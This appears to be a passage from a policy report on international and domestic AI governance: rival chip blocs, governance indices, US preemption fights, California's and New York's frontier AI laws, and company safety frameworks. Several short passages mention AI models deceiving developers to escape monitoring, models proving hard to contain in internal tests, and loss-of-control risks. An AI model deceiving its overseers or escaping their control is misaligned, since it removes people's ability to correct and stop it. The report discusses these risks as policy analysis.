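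### Does rivalry build blocs?

Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in about six months of intense competition over chips. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes India's signature as partly a way to counter competition with China. A few weeks after the group's June meeting in Washington, China launched WAICO. Brookings titled its 2026 article on the season's summits *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

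Countries also have reasons other than rivalry to join. Panama gets a logistics platform, and countries in WAICO may want the training China offers. Rivalry can also weaken an alliance, as in 1946, when Congress stopped the sharing of atomic secrets with Britain.

Stronger blocs don't always mean weaker universal bodies, either. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel alongside Russia and China. Australia, Israel and South Korea, all founding signatories of Pax Silica, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. The US–China dialogue began in the same year that both countries built up their own groups. One year can't establish a correlation, but it does show that allied and universal coordination can increase together.

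### Convergence in 1,041 documents

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) reports convergence in what international bodies publish about AI. The AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) at the University of Cambridge analysed 1,041 documents from eight bodies, expecting to find that competition between the United States and China had split the institutions into rival camps.

The project's first stage, *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024), covered 714 documents published between 2016 and March 2024 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (363), NATO (145), the World Trade Organization (143) and the UN (63). The second, *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), added 327 documents from 2015 to 2024 by the African Union (99), the Southeast Asian group ASEAN (85), the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC (72) and the G20 (71).

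In both stages, a language model helped label the themes in each document, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. They drew a network connecting bodies to themes. In the second stage, the network connected a body to a theme if the body's documents mentioned it at least eight times. Ten themes met this threshold for all four forums, including digital transformation, gender equality, education, work and climate policy.

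The threshold is a raw count, so it is easier to reach with 99 documents than with 71. Some of the themes are so broad that almost any document about AI would touch on them. There was less agreement on the subjects most closely related to controlling developers. "AI Risks" met the threshold only for the African Union and the G20, and "AI and Tech Regulation" only for the African Union and ASEAN.

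Two bodies can also address the same theme and disagree about it. APEC and the G20 want data to flow across borders, while the African Union wants states to control the data that passes through their networks. Turobov and colleagues accept that nobody could merge these approaches into one policy framework, but still call them "functionally equivalent" because each solves a problem that the body's members face. That standard would also make two countries with opposite export policies equivalent.

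The researchers make the stronger claim that different safeguards against biased AI lead to the same safety outcome, but the documents they rely on record only what the forums intend. To show that the outcomes are the same, the researchers would have to measure how much bias remained after each forum's members applied its tools.

Turobov attributes the convergence to shared problems rather than negotiation, and therefore expects it to outlast changes of government. This is plausible for subjects such as floods and schooling, which every government has to deal with. But some of the agreement came from negotiation, since the G20's AI principles of 2019 drew on the OECD's. The eight bodies also overlap in membership, and the United States belongs to six. Turobov is less confident that the convergence will last in an earlier article, *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, where he writes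 that the G20's cooperative record can continue "if leaders choose to sustain it". The documents stop in 2024, before President Trump returned to office and before Pax Silica or WAICO existed.

Coordinated action means that at least one government does something it would not have done without the other. Similar priorities are not enough, since two governments can both make cybersecurity a top priority and then attack each other's networks. Just Security found growing convergence between the American and Chinese AI plans of 2025 in three core areas, although Beijing had framed its approach in opposition to US export controls.

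Turobov and colleagues anticipate the complaint that these forums enforce nothing, and reply that training is a form of enforcement. A country without qualified staff, they argue, can't carry out complex safety checks however strict its rules are. That is a good answer for countries that lack staff, but not for the United States or China, which have the experts and would need to accept limits on their own developers.

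The study suggests that cooperation on climate, health and education could stay high during an AI race, which gives scenario writers a reason to record the subject of an agreement as well as its strength. It is not evidence that states are close to agreeing on limits for frontier AI.

### The case for starting with allies

Small groups of like-minded countries can move faster than bodies with wide membership, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. Their members share goals, and fewer governments can block a decision.

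The UN panel is a partial counterexample. It first met in March 2026 and published a report on 1 July. On 21 September it released a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed only that July. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. By contrast, the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports, partly because governments approve the summaries.

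The UN's AI panel gained speed by giving governments less say. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) warns that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers. It also questions whether the panel can stay free of industry influence, because four of the 40 experts hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. A universal body can therefore assess evidence quickly, but this does not show that one could quickly agree on limits.

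Allies also trust each other more. Testers who find a way to make a model design weapons can tell a friendly government with less fear that it will use the discovery. Fear of revealing too much also made inspections difficult during the Cold War. Experts from rival countries can still discuss less sensitive questions before their governments do. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), unofficial dialogues on computing thresholds, registers of models and ways to evaluate risk informed later official talks.

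The allies also have leverage if they control the chips that outsiders need, because they can offer access in return for compliance. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked partly this way. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside, but those countries could end the restrictions by joining. A group that exists to keep advanced chips from China can make a similar offer only if it is willing to sell them once China accepts the rules.

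### The case for including rivals from the start

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI systems, so an agreement without one of the two countries doesn't cover a large part of the danger. How much this matters depends on what the country outside the agreement does next.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of the danger from frontier AI comes from a group of allies and 25% from their rival. A strict pact among the allies removes 60% of the danger on their side, which leaves 55% of the original total. A weaker pact that includes the rival removes 40% of the danger on both sides, which leaves 60%. The allied pact looks slightly better. But if the rival sees a chance to catch up and takes more risks, the danger from its side grows. If that danger rises by more than a fifth, from 25% to above 30% of the original total, the universal pact is safer.

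A rival that sees the allies slow down may instead feel less pressure to race, in which case the allied pact does even better than the example suggests. Planners who compare the two approaches have to assume something about how the rival will react, and they should state that assumption.

Excluding a rival may also encourage it to found its own institutions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, states that dislike existing bodies can turn to friendlier ones or create alternatives, and wider participation can reduce this. It therefore approved of Britain's decision to invite China to the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. WAICO looks like one such alternative. China proposed it five months before Pax Silica began, so Pax Silica can't have been the original cause, though earlier export controls may have been. Britain's earlier invitation to one summit did not prevent China from proposing a rival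 institution.

A larger membership can make an agreement vaguer. Global Partners Digital (2026) describes a gathering that covered almost every AI topic, and reports that it was hard to build a broad coalition there for practical measures. It discusses a coalition of "middle powers" as a possible way forward. Such a group would leave out both great powers, so neither could veto its decisions, but it would have little direct control over frontier developers. It would not fit well on a scale from allied to universal, because its members might be allies of neither power.

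Whether an allied bloc or a universal agreement works better probably depends on the subject. Allies can begin with sensitive tests and security, where trust matters most. Rivals should be included from the start in sharing warnings about runaway systems, because these warnings are of little use if the other great power never receives them. Limits on frontier development are the hardest case, because they require both the rivals' participation and a degree of trust that the rivals lack.

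### Who is in, what is covered and how binding it is

A scenario builder can replace the single coordination score with three entries.

| Entry | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Who is in | One great power and its partners; middle powers alone; the two great powers alone; nearly all states, including both great powers |
| What is covered | Trade and supply chains; evidence and testing; warnings of incidents; limits on developers |
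| How binding it is | Political statement; treaty; treaty with inspections |

These values make 48 combinations, far too many for a scenario set, and several arrangements can exist at once, so the entries work better as notes attached to each scenario than as three more axes. A planner with room for only one coordination axis should choose the entry that best fits the project's subject. A trade ministry might care most about which bloc controls chips. For a project on catastrophic risk, the ends of the axis could be "no limits that bind both the United States and China" and "limits that bind both, with inspections". A narrow treaty between these two hostile powers would move a scenario a long way along that axis, while Pax Silica could double in size without moving it.

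## Country data and the trouble with global averages

Several institutes score countries on how well they govern AI. If countries with strict rules at home also took part in more international agreements, that would be a reason to put domestic control and coordination on one axis. The published scores are a poor test of this because most of them mix these variables with others, such as the size of a country's AI industry. They also leave out great-power rivalry, which is a relation between states and so can't be scored for a single country.

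### What the indices measure

The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses how far governments in 195 countries can use AI to benefit the public. Its 69 indicators feed six scores: policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The six scores do not seem to be weighted equally, since France's average 83.0 but its published total is 80.8.

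*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares 40 countries, giving equal weight to AI development, the governance environment (including recorded AI incidents), governance instruments such as laws, and effectiveness. The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, also covers 40 economies and gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability.

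| Index | United States | China | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | 1st | 8th | From 2nd (France) to 73rd (Slovakia) |
| AGILE Index | 2nd | 1st | Germany in the top group, the Netherlands and Sweden in the next |
| Global AI Governance Index | 1st | 2nd | France and Germany in the second group |

Countries score higher on all three indices for building AI as well as for controlling it. The Fudan index even counts the supply of open-weight models, so a country can raise its governance score by releasing models that other countries' rules cannot contain.

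The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to measuring domestic control than the Readiness Index does. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classes the Global Index under governance and responsibility, and the Readiness Index under development and adoption. The second edition of the Global Index, from July 2026, covers 135 countries, which score only about 35 out of 100 on average, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

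The indices can rate the same country very differently. Ireland has the highest governance score of all 195 countries in the Readiness Index, while Zeng and colleagues list it among the countries whose governance tools lag behind their AI research. Levy Yeyati (2025) found similar differences among the leading readiness indices, and argues that they give too much weight to formal strategies and patents.

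Even a score labelled "governance" may have little to do with power over frontier developers. In the Readiness Index, the United States scores 82.5 on governance and the average EU member 83.3, although Congress has passed nothing like the AI Act. EU members range from 70.6 (Croatia) to 94.6 (Ireland), though the same Act applies to all of them. International cooperation is one part of the policy capacity score, on which the United States and China both get 92.5, even though the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI and China voted for it.

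### Laws on paper and the capacity to enforce them

Zeng and colleagues publish clear rules for scoring legislation. A country gets 100 points for a comprehensive AI law in force, 50 for a draft or a law not yet in force, and 0 for neither. Two other indicators are scored 100 or 0, one for laws on particular kinds of AI and the other for data protection laws that cover AI. The three scores do not depend on inspectors, fines or court cases.

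Under these rules, South Korea would have risen from 50 to 100 on the first indicator when its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, even though the ministry had promised not to impose fines for a time. Executive orders can also count as laws. Zeng and colleagues attribute the United States' fall from first to second place mainly to a more lenient policy on AI legislation, including the repeal of President Biden's order. But their scoring rules still list the United States as an example of a country with a comprehensive AI law in force, so it is unclear how many points it lost because of the repeal.

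The Global Index on Responsible AI found evidence that countries with active frameworks were implementing them in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South, according to EU-Africa Chamber. Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people* reports that enforcement capacity and oversight are lagging behind the growth in laws and strategies. Counting laws therefore overstates domestic control, probably by more in poorer countries.

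General measures of good government do not capture a state's control over its AI companies. Zeng and colleagues combine several such measures, including the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, and China ranks near the bottom of their 40 countries. Yet China has firmer control over its AI companies than most of the countries above it. The World Bank's indicators cover political freedom and corruption as well as effectiveness, and a state can score badly on the first two and still make a developer obey.

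### Where frontier development takes place

In 2025 the United States attracted $285.9 billion of the world's $344.7 billion in private AI investment, or 83%, according to Stanford figures cited in Cai and Guan's *The Differentiated Global South* (2026). China attracted $12.4 billion, less than 4%, and Britain $5.9 billion. These figures understate China's total investment because they exclude public money. Iida and colleagues put state investment in the Chinese chip industry at more than $140 billion.

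Finished models are split more evenly between the United States and China, but are almost as concentrated overall. The two countries produced most of the notable models of 2025, and the other countries in the figures that Cai and Guan cite produced fewer than ten in total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the source of those figures, also describes advanced model development and large-scale computing as concentrated in a few countries.

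Data centre counts give a rough idea of where computing power is. The trade publication AI News reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Cai and Guan cite a commercial database that lists 4,438 in the United States and about 369 in China. A small server hall counts the same as a giant training site in these figures, so they do not measure shares of computing power.

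Chip production is even more concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan. Weighting countries by investment would give nearly all the weight to the United States, while weighting them by chip production would give it to Taiwan, which has no comparable role in training models.

### One set of scores, three summaries

Take an invented world of five countries, each scored from 0 to 100 for its control over AI developers. The first scores 20 and hosts 75% of frontier development. The second scores 60 and hosts 20%. The other three score 80 each and share the remaining 5%. The plain average is 64. Weighted by frontier development, the average is

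0.75 × 20 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.05 × 80 = 31

and the minimum is 20. The three summaries also respond differently to reform.

| Change | Plain average | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 31 | 20 |
| The three smallest hosts rise from 80 to 100 | 76 | 32 | 20 |
| The largest host rises from 20 to 40 | 68 | 46 | 40 |

In the second row, average AI governance improves by 12 points even though the rules stay the same for the developers who do 95% of the frontier work.

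The weighted average can also be higher than the plain one. Suppose the largest host scored 80, the three smallest hosted equal amounts, and one of those three scored 20. The plain average would still be 64 and the minimum 20, but the weighted average would be 75.

The Readiness Index has this second pattern. Its first release, in December 2025, put the global average at 41.4, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025). Weighting countries by private investment would raise the average to at least 73, because the United States scores 88.4 and has 83% of the investment. An index of binding safety duties on developers would probably be closer to the original example, with a weighted average well below the unweighted one.

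### Which summary fits which danger

A global public good benefits every country, including those that did nothing to provide it. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts such goods by whose effort determines the result. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest effort, because the disease could spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid would depend on the best single effort. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of what all countries do.

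Keeping a dangerous model off the internet is a weakest-effort problem, because a release in one country undercuts the bans in all the others. The right summary is therefore the minimum level of regulation among countries that can build such a model. Guinea-Bissau comes last in the Readiness Index, but its lack of AI rules endangers hardly anyone abroad. As training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to build the model, and the minimum can fall even if no government weakens its rules.

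The total risk from laboratory accidents is closer to a sum of the risks from each project. If control reduces each project's risk in proportion to the score, the weighted average fits. In the original example, control would remove 31% of the danger. The average no longer fits if a single escaped system could cause a global catastrophe. In that case, the country with the weakest control would again deserve special attention, even if it did little of the work.

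Safety research can depend on the best single effort. If one institute invents a reliable test for dangerous abilities, it can share the test with everyone, so the highest score, 80 in the example, would be the useful number. Other countries would still have to use the test, and getting them to do so is a problem of one of the other two types.

An average that counts every country equally suits few questions about frontier AI. It describes the typical government, which could help a development bank decide how widely to offer training for regulators. An average weighted by population would be better for questions about unfair decisions by local employers or lenders, because it describes the typical person's protection.

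A planner can't score "global governance strength" as one number without first specifying the danger. For frontier AI, an axis for domestic control should describe the states that host the developers, currently mainly the United States and China. Their levels of control differ, so an average would be a medium score that fits neither. A scenario set might do better to put American control on the axis and state China's separately in each story.

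### Capability and orientation in the Global South

Cai and Guan group countries into types instead of ranking them, because a ranking implies that all countries are moving along the same path. The four main types combine a country's capability with its orientation, meaning what its government wants from AI governance. They assess capability from data on infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions, and orientation from the government's strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships.

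| Type | Capability | Orientation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | AI for farming, health, education and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Flexible regional guidelines | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Own rules and computing infrastructure | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia |
| External-embedding | Weak | Rules adopted from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Pacific and Caribbean states |

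The last two types do not fit on a merged axis. External-embedding states adopt international templates but lack the staff to apply them, so their formal alignment coexists with weak domestic control. Sovereignty-shaping states have more capacity and use some of it to avoid depending on anyone else's rules. Among these countries, those better able to regulate may be less willing to adopt common rules, the opposite of what a merged axis assumes.

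The typology can't show how strong that pattern is. Cai and Guan treat capability as the main cause of a government's choices, so they did not set out to test whether the two are independent. They also allow one country to belong to different types on different issues. No state in the table is a leading frontier developer, so the typology is better evidence about who will adopt rules than about who will restrain the most powerful systems.

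### Why there is no usable correlation yet

The AGILE Index comes closest to providing a test, because Zeng and colleagues score national legislation and international participation separately. Each score makes up only one twenty-eighth of the total, so a test would have to correlate the two scores directly rather than use the overall ranking. None of the indices described here includes such a correlation.

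The participation score would be a weak measure of coordination. It covers nine declarations, agreements and meetings, plus membership of a technical standards committee, and none of these obliges a state to limit its developers. Many countries joined nearly everything, and all 40 except the United States and Israel had signed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. France, Japan and South Korea took part the most, though only France had a comprehensive law in force. Under the scoring rules, France would get 100 for that law, while Japan and South Korea would get 50 each because theirs was still a draft or had not yet taken effect.

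Wealth could also produce a correlation by itself, because rich countries have more laws and more diplomats. High-income countries average 58 on governance instruments and the others 38. Nor are the countries independent cases. Fourteen EU members and Norway appear in the index under the same AI Act, which leaves about 26 separate decisions on comprehensive legislation among 40 countries. With 26 independent cases, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.39 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.31 for 40 cases.

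A sound estimate would need yearly records of the orders regulators issued in each country with frontier developers, and of whether companies obeyed them. It would also need records of which binding international commitments each state made and whether it kept them, and a measure of hostility between each pair of states. Only a few countries host frontier developers, so the sample would stay small for years even if the records were perfect. Researchers could enlarge it with data on older technologies that many countries regulate, such as civil nuclear power or aviation, though AI may work differently.

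### Differences between countries and changes over time

A scenario describes how the world changes, whereas an index compares countries at one date. The two can lead to opposite conclusions, as in this invented example.

| Country | Domestic control, 2025 | Coordination, 2025 | Domestic control, 2030 | Coordination, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
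| C | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

In each year, the countries with more control also coordinate more, with a correlation of 1. Yet in every country control rose by 10 points while coordination fell by 10. A planner who merged the two variables because of the 2025 data would have had no scenario in which they moved in opposite directions.

Successive editions of an index are hard to compare because their methods often differ. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the Readiness Index between 2024 and 2025. Between those editions, the index's makers also changed its central question and replaced three equally weighted pillars, which UCLA's *Data Critique* describes, with the present six. The first release of the 2025 edition ranked China sixth, but a correction the following month moved it to eighth. The OECD's *AI Index*, which began in 2026 and is not meant as a ranking, comes with a warning to interpret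 year-to-year changes with care.

Single-country histories avoid some of these problems, though each is only one case. In the United States, domestic control and international participation both fell in early 2025, when a new president ended the reporting duty and did not sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. They diverged in September 2026, when he agreed to the incident channel with China but kept most rules for developers voluntary.

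## Federal, state and company rules inside one country

AI developers in the United States face state laws as well as mostly voluntary federal rules, and they also write safety rules for themselves. A score for American domestic control that counts only federal rules leaves out the other two. One score can cover all three if they tend to move together, but otherwise domestic control is itself several axes merged into one.

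### Washington against the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. It had been the top priority of technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). A Democrat and a Republican co-sponsored the amendment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The vote left states free to regulate but created no federal rule.

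California's legislature had already passed a strict bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the provisions lawmakers removed, including yearly independent audits, fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In mid-2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier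 AI law.

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It set up a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" rules, but the order itself repeals nothing. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal law that would override state ones, which is known as preemption. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC is a campaigning organisation, but Cooley's lawyers likewise advised companies that the California and New York laws would stand until Congress or the courts acted.

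States can also repeal their own AI laws without federal preemption. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal of July 2026 singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that the state had already repealed.

Two bills in Congress would combine preemption with new federal duties. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained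 it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte and others introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Neither bill had become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

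The court cases so far concern other kinds of state law. xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on tools that create fake nude images. In September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI also failed to get an injunction against a California law on disclosing training data, and took that case to a federal appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A ruling that compulsory disclosure violates free speech could also weaken SB 53, which works largely through disclosure.

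### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change;
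- summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including when the developer breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

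RAISE uses the same thresholds and nearly the same framework. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. Large developers must also file a statement naming anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York's law could become stricter without another vote.

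The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue at most 0.005% of that revenue for a violation, whereas the EU can fine it up to 3%.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which caused no known injuries, might therefore not qualify unless the model had also deceived OpenAI.

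| Duty on a large frontier developer | Federal law | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, in stages from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical incidents | No | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Pay for an outside audit | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Hold back a dangerous model | No | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it |

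The same company can therefore have almost no federal safety duties and several binding state ones. State borders matter little, because a developer that sells nationwide is unlikely to build a separate model for California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have created a "de facto national" standard. That description is more accurate about who must comply than about how strict the rules are.

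### Preemption can lower or raise the total

Suppose federal safety rules score 10 out of 100 for strictness and state rules score 40. A company has to obey both, so in practice it faces the stricter score of 40. If Congress preempts the state laws, the new score depends on what it puts in their place.

| Federal action | Federal score | State score | What companies face |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 40 |
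| Preemption with no new duties | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Preemption with rules copied from the states | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Preemption with strict, compulsory audits | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A federal minimum that states may exceed | 30 | 40 | 40 |

The federal score is a poor guide to the total. In the second row, it stays at 10 while companies' obligations fall by three-quarters. In the third, it quadruples while their obligations stay the same.

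The 2025 moratorium belongs in the second row. The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act would probably come closer to the fourth, at least on paper, because they would require audits and California and New York do not. Much would depend on who enforced the federal rules. A president who dislikes regulation could decline to enforce an audit law, but to stop enforcement of today's state laws he would have to persuade or defeat several state attorneys general. A three-year freeze would also stop states from responding to new dangers at a time when AI might change a great deal.

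The state laws make some room for a federal standard. California lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. These can include non-binding guidance, but a developer that chooses this route and then ignores the guidance breaks California law. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. These clauses govern what the states accept voluntarily, so they would not stop Congress from overriding the laws. The consultancy KPMG (2026) considers it unclear whether they would even reduce the risk of a challenge under Trump's order.

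State laws may also make federal ones more likely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, describes the states as test beds and finds that the Great American AI Act draft and the state bills share the same core measures. Federal and state control could then increase together after years of diverging, which a planner who measured them in 2026 would not have predicted.

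### How a company safety framework works

In May 2024, before any of these state laws existed, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks. Companies carry out such pledges through frontier safety frameworks, which are essentially sets of if-then promises.

To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with a danger, such as large-scale hacking, and describes an ability that would make it serious, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. The developer then tests each new model for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework prescribes safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft, filters on the model's answers, or access for vetted users only. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer should delay the release.

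Each step can fail. Suppose the tests catch 80% of dangerous models, managers apply the safeguards in 90% of those cases, and the safeguards then prevent 90% of the harm. The framework then prevents about 65% of the harm. A law that makes companies publish their frameworks does not change any of these percentages unless publicity or the fear of a fine changes what the companies do.

The developer sets the thresholds in its framework, usually runs the tests and decides what the results mean. It can also rewrite the framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient, though California now requires it to explain the change publicly.

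### Company rules under pressure in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to a limited set of vetted organisations because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul pledge but stresses that the outcome depended entirely on the developer, since no authority could have compelled the restriction. SB 53, which was in force by then, barely changes that conclusion. If Anthropic had broken its own framework by releasing the model widely, California could have sought a fine, but the act gave it no power to block the release.

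One company's restraint is also weak evidence that others will hold back. If four developers each had a 90% chance of holding back a comparable model and decided independently, all four would do so only 66% of the time. With ten developers, the figure falls to 35%. In reality, their decisions affect each other, because a company has less reason to hold back once a competitor has released something similar.

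Anthropic's limited release prompted the federal government to act, but more forcefully on foreign access than on safety. The White House briefly considered requiring a review before release, and its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe", but the June order left the review voluntary. Ten days after the order, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

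A second test came in November, when Anthropic said in its amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if AI has sped up the development of new models by a set amount or is expected to. Anthropic based its statement on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up.

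The expectation clause is a strength, because a company that waited for proof might act too late. But an expectation is hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic made the statement in a filing covered by securities law, which punishes companies that mislead investors. An old law unrelated to AI therefore gave a voluntary safety policy some legal weight.

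The Chinese developer Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights in November and can no longer filter requests to downloaded copies. A developer that plans to release a model's weights has to build most of its safeguards into the model beforehand, and people who download it may be able to train the missing skills back in.

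Later that month Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal would not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

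These doubts expose a weakness in any framework that concentrates on release. SB 53 does require developers to assess the risks of internal use. It also protects staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a model escape might not be covered. New York removed the whistleblower section from RAISE.

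### Do company rules replace the law or grow with it?

On one account, company rules substitute for law. Developers restrain themselves where the state does not, partly to show that legislation is unnecessary, and relax once regulators take over. Company self-governance would then weaken as domestic control tightened.

The American record offers some support. Companies made the Seoul pledges before any American state had a frontier safety law, Anthropic restricted Mythos when nobody could force it to, and six companies signed Trump's voluntary accord in September 2026 while federal legislation stalled. Industry opposition also helped remove compulsory outside evaluations from RAISE and SB 53, which suggests that companies accept commitments more readily when they keep control of the decisions.

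On the other account, law and company rules grow together. SB 53 is good evidence for this. California's legislators wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough, so the law made the practice compulsory. CSIS calls the process "coevolution" and finds that modest bills which mirrored industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. Anthropic had also published a proposed framework for legislators. Many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners helped draft both the state bills and the EU's code of practice, which partly explains the resemblance.

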